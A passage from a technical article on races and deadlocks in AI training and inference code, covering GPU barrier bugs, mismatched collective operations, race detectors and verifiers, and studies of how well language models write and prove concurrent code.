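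The team would still have to justify its assumptions under DO-333. For a kernel like xv6, someone has to review the final theorem and the models of the processor, memory and devices, and then explain to the regulator why those models match the flight hardware, but nobody needs to read the 1.6 million lines of proof.

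## Races and deadlocks in AI infrastructure code

Developers of the software that trains and serves AI models can choose freely among proofs, ordinary analyzers and language models, because aviation's rules don't apply to it. A race in this code can corrupt a model's numbers without causing a crash, and a deadlock can leave many expensive processors idle for hours.

### What runs at the same time

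AI models run mainly on GPUs, which execute one small program, called a kernel, in thousands of threads at once. This kind of kernel is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. On NVIDIA's GPUs, 32 threads form a warp and usually execute each instruction together. Several warps form a block, whose threads share a small, fast memory. All threads can also access the GPU's much larger global memory. Threads in a block coordinate mostly through barriers rather than locks.

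An ordinary program on the CPU starts the kernels by placing them in queues, which NVIDIA calls streams, and continues without waiting for the results. Kernels in different streams can run at the same time. Large models need many GPUs, typically with one process per GPU. These processes exchange numbers through collective operations, which every process in a group must join. In an all-reduce, for example, each process contributes a list of numbers and receives the sum of all the lists.

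An inference server's scheduler assigns GPU memory to new requests while the GPU is still working on earlier ones. If a user disconnects and the scheduler reassigns the memory for their request too early, the GPU may still write to it, much as `serve` writes to the freed session in the web example. NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer*, a set of run-time checkers, can report memory that one stream frees while another is still using it. It would probably miss this mistake in a server that reserves one large block of memory at startup and divides it up itself, because such a server never frees the memory.

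### A missing barrier

The following kernel adds to each array element the value of its right-hand neighbor. It is simplified from an example in Imperial College London's *GPUVerify*. A block of 64 threads, numbered 0 to 63, runs the kernel on a 65-element array in the block's shared memory.

```c
1  void add_neighbour(int *a, int t) {   /* t: this thread's number */
2      int temp = a[t + 1];
3      barrier();
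4      a[t] = a[t] + temp;
5  }
```

The barrier makes every thread finish reading its neighbor's value before any thread changes one. Suppose the programmer leaves it out, and elements 31, 32 and 33 contain 1, 2 and 3. Threads 31 and 32 belong to different warps, so the following can happen:

| Step | Thread 31 | Thread 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | reads 3 from `a[33]` |
| 2 | | writes 2 + 3 = 5 to `a[32]` |
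| 3 | reads 5 from `a[32]`, which should still be 2 | |
| 4 | writes 1 + 5 = 6 to `a[31]` instead of 3 | |

If the threads in each warp run in lockstep, only this one element of the 64 can be wrong, and only if the second warp gets ahead of the first. A test may therefore never trigger the race.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how the same omission could occur in a model-written kernel of about 300 lines that multiplies two matrices. In each round of a loop, the threads copy a strip of each matrix into shared memory and multiply the strips. Without a barrier at the end of the round, a thread can overwrite a strip that another thread is still reading. The kernel can still pass every test because a particular GPU may always finish the reads first, though the programming model doesn't guarantee that order.

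Even if the race occurs during a test, the test may pass. Floating-point numbers are rounded after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different sums. Tests for GPU kernels therefore usually allow some deviation from a reference result. Suppose one output is the sum of 4,096 products, each equal to 1, and the race replaces one of them with 1.5. The sum becomes 4,096.5, an error of 0.012%. A test with a 1% tolerance would pass, even if 80 of the products were wrong by the same amount. The test is more likely to fail if positive and negative products largely cancel out, since the same error is then a larger share of the result.

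### Collectives in different orders

Suppose two processes both need to run collective operations A and B, and each GPU runs its operations one at a time:

| Step | GPU 0 | GPU 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | starts A and waits for GPU 1 to join | starts B and waits for GPU 0 to join |
| 2 | keeps B in its queue until A finishes | keeps A in its queue until B finishes |

Neither operation can finish. This is the same circular wait as with `lock_a` and `lock_b`, although the code contains no locks. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive Deadlock Prevention for GPU Collective Communication*, explain that separate streams help only if the GPU has enough free resources to run both operations. Even then, the processes can deadlock if each GPU starts one operation and then waits for all its running work to finish before starting the other. Some ordinary memory allocations make a GPU wait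 in this way. In one PyTorch bug report, a process hung while allocating memory after a collective, and the problem disappeared when someone added a pause between the collective and the allocation.

Pan and colleagues also simulated how often out-of-order collectives cause deadlocks. With 64 GPUs, 1,600 collectives per GPU and a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong order, 9.97% of simulated runs deadlocked. This is close to the 9.7% expected if every mistake caused a deadlock (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^(64 × 1,600)). Because the researchers chose the error rate, the result shows how quickly rare mistakes add up but not how often real training jobs hang. Their library avoids these deadlocks by interrupting a collective that seems stuck and letting another run.

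Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300*, describe a real case at Samsung SDS. They were training a language model on 16 GPUs and had given each process the same number of text records. The records varied in length, so process 3 ended up with 30,835 blocks of text and process 11 with 30,888. After about five hours, the following happened:

1. Process 3 ran out of data and left the training loop.
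2. It started an all-reduce that was supposed to make all processes wait before saving the model.
3. The other 15 were still training and had started a different collective to combine their results.
4. Each side waited for the other to join its operation.

A 16-GPU job hung for three hours without an error message, wasting 48 GPU-hours. Reported utilization did not expose the hang, because 15 of the GPUs still showed 100%. Their power draw, however, had fallen from around 1,000 watts to about 190, which suggested that they were only waiting. A log of each process's collectives then showed that the collectives did not match across processes.

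Unlike the missing barrier, this bug doesn't depend on timing. Given the same data, the processes reach the mismatch on every full run, but a short trial run misses it because it ends before any process runs out of data. Kim and colleagues fixed the bug by having the processes agree on the smallest block count and all stop there, which discards about 0.085% of the text. They also added a 2.7-second check before each run.

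### Studies of bugs in AI frameworks

Large surveys have found many kinds of bugs in AI frameworks. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022) sorted 1,000 bugs from four frameworks into 13 root causes and six symptoms. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) sorted bugs in distributed training and inference into 28 root causes and 34 symptoms. These numbers cover bugs of all kinds, so they don't indicate how many are races or deadlocks.

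In *Sound and Partially-Complete Static Analysis of Data-Races in GPU Programs*, Liew, Cogumbreiro and Lange searched GitHub for code changes whose descriptions mention fixing a race. They collected six affected GPU kernels, four from a molecular simulation library and two from Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training language models. This search finds only races that someone noticed, fixed and described in those words, so the count doesn't show how common such races are.

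### What the GPU analyzers guarantee

A kernel that synchronizes only through barriers is much easier to analyze than a program with locks. Barriers divide its execution into intervals. Let *R(t)* be the memory locations that thread *t* reads during an interval, and *W(t)* those it writes. The kernel has no race if, in every interval and for all threads *s* ≠ *t*:

*W(s)* ∩ *W(t)* = ∅ and *W(s)* ∩ *R(t)* = ∅

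In `add_neighbour`, thread *t* reads only element *t* + 1 before the barrier and writes nothing. After the barrier, it reads and writes only element *t*. Both intervals meet the condition. Without the barrier, the two intervals become one, in which thread 32 writes element 32 and thread 31 reads it, so the condition fails.

GPUVerify, an open-source analyzer, tries to prove this condition for all inputs. Betts, Chong and colleagues (2014), in *The Design and Implementation of a Verification Technique for GPU Kernels*, prove that it's enough to consider two arbitrary threads, because a race involves only two. GPUVerify turns the kernel into a sequential program that carries out both threads' steps in a fixed order, records their memory accesses and checks for overlaps. It doesn't need to try other interleavings, because a race-free kernel that synchronizes only with barriers gives the same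 result in all of them. It approximates the effects of the remaining threads by letting shared memory contain values they might have written, as well as some they couldn't have.

If GPUVerify verifies a kernel, the kernel has no data races and no barrier divergence, an error in which threads of the same block reach different barriers. Bardsley, Betts and colleagues ran it on 564 kernels in *Engineering a Static Verification Tool for GPU Kernels*. It verified 422, reported possible errors in 115 and ran out of time on 27. They expected most of the 115 to be false alarms, often because GPUVerify had failed to infer the conditions that stay true throughout a loop.

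Faial tracks which locations each thread accesses, but not the values stored there. Its successor, FaialAA, by Liew and colleagues, can also identify some alarms as certainly true, when neither the array positions nor the branches that lead to them depend on values it had to approximate. In `add_neighbour`, the positions depend only on the thread number, so an alarm about the missing barrier would be certain. If the code wrote to `a[p[t]]`, a race would depend on whether `p` contains the same number twice, and FaialAA would classify the alarm as potential. FaialAA's analysis was exact for 59.5% of 2,770 kernels.

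FaialAA gave the right answer for both the faulty and the fixed versions of five of the six kernels from GitHub. GPUVerify did so for two. It wrongly reported both faulty Megatron-LM kernels as race-free because it ignored some accesses to arrays of a generic type. These two errors, like Goblint's two, came from faults in the tool, not in the method's proof.

NVIDIA's racecheck, part of Compute Sanitizer, is a dynamic detector, so it can't show that a kernel is free of races. It checks only the memory that a block's threads share, not global memory. It can also look for some deadlocks at barriers inside a kernel by reporting any wait that exceeds a time limit, but it raises false alarms if the limit is too short. Its race detection can also be wrong, and NVIDIA's release notes list fixes for both false alarms and missed races.

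### False alarms and the missing CPU code

In *Towards an Accurate GPU Data Race Detector*, Nayak, Ghosh and Basu (2026) compared these static analyzers with their own static tool, HGRD, and with iGUARD, a dynamic detector that covers global memory. They used 22 programs, seven of which contained races, 15 in total.

| Tool | Real races reported | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUVerify | 9 | 35 |
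| FaialAA, at most one report per kernel | 5 | 16 |
| iGUARD | 6 | 0 |
| HGRD | 15 | 0 |

The static tools raised most of their false alarms because they analyzed the kernel without the CPU code that starts it. For example, one kernel copies the upper half of a matrix to the lower half. It would have a race if the matrix had 32 rows and one column, but the CPU code accepts only square matrices. HGRD reads such conditions from the CPU code and passes them to a solver.

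HGRD's perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on other code, because its developers chose the programs, and 12 of the 15 race-free ones illustrate the kinds of information that HGRD takes from the CPU code. But the cause they identified also matters elsewhere. On 226 older kernels, FaialAA reported undocumented races in ten, with alarms it classified as certainly true. Seven of the ten turned out to be race-free once Liew and colleagues corrected the conditions on the inputs. FaialAA classifies an alarm as true if some permitted input causes a race, so the alarm's usefulness depends on how accurately the permitted inputs are described.

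### Concurrent code written by models

Language models now write many GPU kernels and much other concurrent code. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 23 models write concurrent Java. It used 43 textbook problems and 72 variants, which a model wrote and people checked. Each problem limits the number of threads and loop repetitions so that the model checker Java PathFinder (JPF) can explore the program's interleavings. JPF stops at a time limit or at ten times the depth it needed for a correct solution. A program passes if it compiles and JPF reports no race, deadlock, uncaught exception or other error.

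| Model | Passed on one try | Passed at least once in three tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 62% |

Many weaker models failed mostly because their code didn't compile. Among the strongest models, uncaught exceptions, races and deadlocks were more common. JPF reported six races and two deadlocks in GPT-5's programs, and seven races and five deadlocks in Claude Opus 4.1's. Some models wrote thread-safe code that never started a second thread.

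The pass rates only approximate correctness. In 15 of Claude's 37 failures, JPF itself stopped early, for instance because it ran out of resources. If all 15 programs were correct, Claude's rate would be 81%. Huang and colleagues also read 115 programs that had passed and found nine that were wrong, mostly because they sent the wrong values between threads or didn't do what the problem asked. Newer models would probably score higher, but the problems were short textbook exercises.

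### Proofs for model-written kernels

Researchers are also using models to prove model-written kernels correct. *ProofWright* (2025) proved memory safety and the absence of races for 74% of the kernels a model wrote for a standard set of tasks, taking about three minutes per kernel. It also found subtle errors that tests had missed. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks whether two kernels compute the same result. For a defined class of kernels that includes many used in AI, the tool never rejects an equivalent pair.

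LARK, the system by Zhang and colleagues, first proves that a kernel meets the condition on *R* and *W*, then proves that it computes the same function as a short reference program. Language models write the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verifies them. With the model GLM 5.3, LARK verified 10 of 12 basic kernels in NVIDIA's low-level language, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it verified all five of the more complex ones. It also rejected all 42 kernels in which the researchers had planted an error, including six with a removed or misplaced barrier.

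LARK verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used AI software. In the tenth, from the llm.c library, it found a race in which one thread reads a value that another is writing. The kernel never uses that value, so no test of the results could reveal the race. LARK rejects any kernel with a race, even one that developers might reasonably call harmless, because the rest of its proof assumes there are no races.

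These proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they don't cover rounding or overflow. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports model-written kernels that pass both ordinary tests and checks based on exact arithmetic but compute wrong results. LARK also rejects kernels with atomic operations or asynchronous copying, which many fast kernels use.

### Which approach suits which code

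The case for sound analysis is much stronger for GPU kernels than for ordinary C programs. A kernel is usually short, its threads all run the same code, and its array indices are often simple functions of the thread number. GPUVerify verified 75% of its 564 kernels, a far larger share than Goblint achieved on whole C programs. A team that writes kernels should therefore try sound analysis first and use tests mainly for rounding errors.

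This advantage mostly disappears in the code that connects many GPUs. To prevent Samsung's deadlock, all processes in a group must start the same collectives in the same order. Whether they do can depend on the length of the training texts, a Python loop, a saving routine and a communication library, and no analyzer described here covers that combination. A language model can read all of these parts and suggest that one process might finish early. A developer can easily test this by giving two processes slightly different amounts of data and checking whether they hang at the end. Having a model suggest bugs and then running the code to confirm them is therefore the more promising approach for such code, although the studies above didn't measure how many of these bugs models find.

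The kernels in inference servers suit exact analysis, but a scheduler bug that reuses memory too early resembles the ksmbd bug that o3 found, because understanding it requires knowing which requests may still be running.

### When the writer and the reviewer are the same model

A model that writes a kernel and then reviews it may miss the same race twice. Suppose a model leaves races in 10 of 100 kernels, and its reviews catch 80% of races in other people's code. It might catch only half of its own, because it already missed them while writing. That would leave five kernels with races, instead of the two that would remain at the 80% rate.

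The results from Huang and colleagues suggest that a model tends to fail the same problems repeatedly. GPT-5 failed 22.6% of problems on one try. If its failures were independent and all problems equally hard, it would fail all three tries on 0.226³, or about 1.2%, of the problems, which is one or two of the 115. It failed all three on ten. The other models in the table show the same pattern. Some of the problems may be hard for every model or may exceed JPF's limits, and reviewing code is a different task from writing it. Still, asking the same model again adds less than an independent check would.

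A second opinion can still help. In LARK, one model-based analyst decides whether a failed proof is worth continuing, and another reviews any decision to stop. The second analyst disputed 11 of 20 decisions to stop, including all three in which the first had wrongly judged a correct kernel faulty. Because those three errors were false alarms, they don't show how often a reviewer would catch a race that the writer had missed.

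A solver, a proof checker or a test run doesn't share the model's biases, so it is a safer second check than another prompt, but only for the property it checks. In LARK, a model also translates the reference program into Lean. No proof covers that translation, so the researchers test it against the original program.
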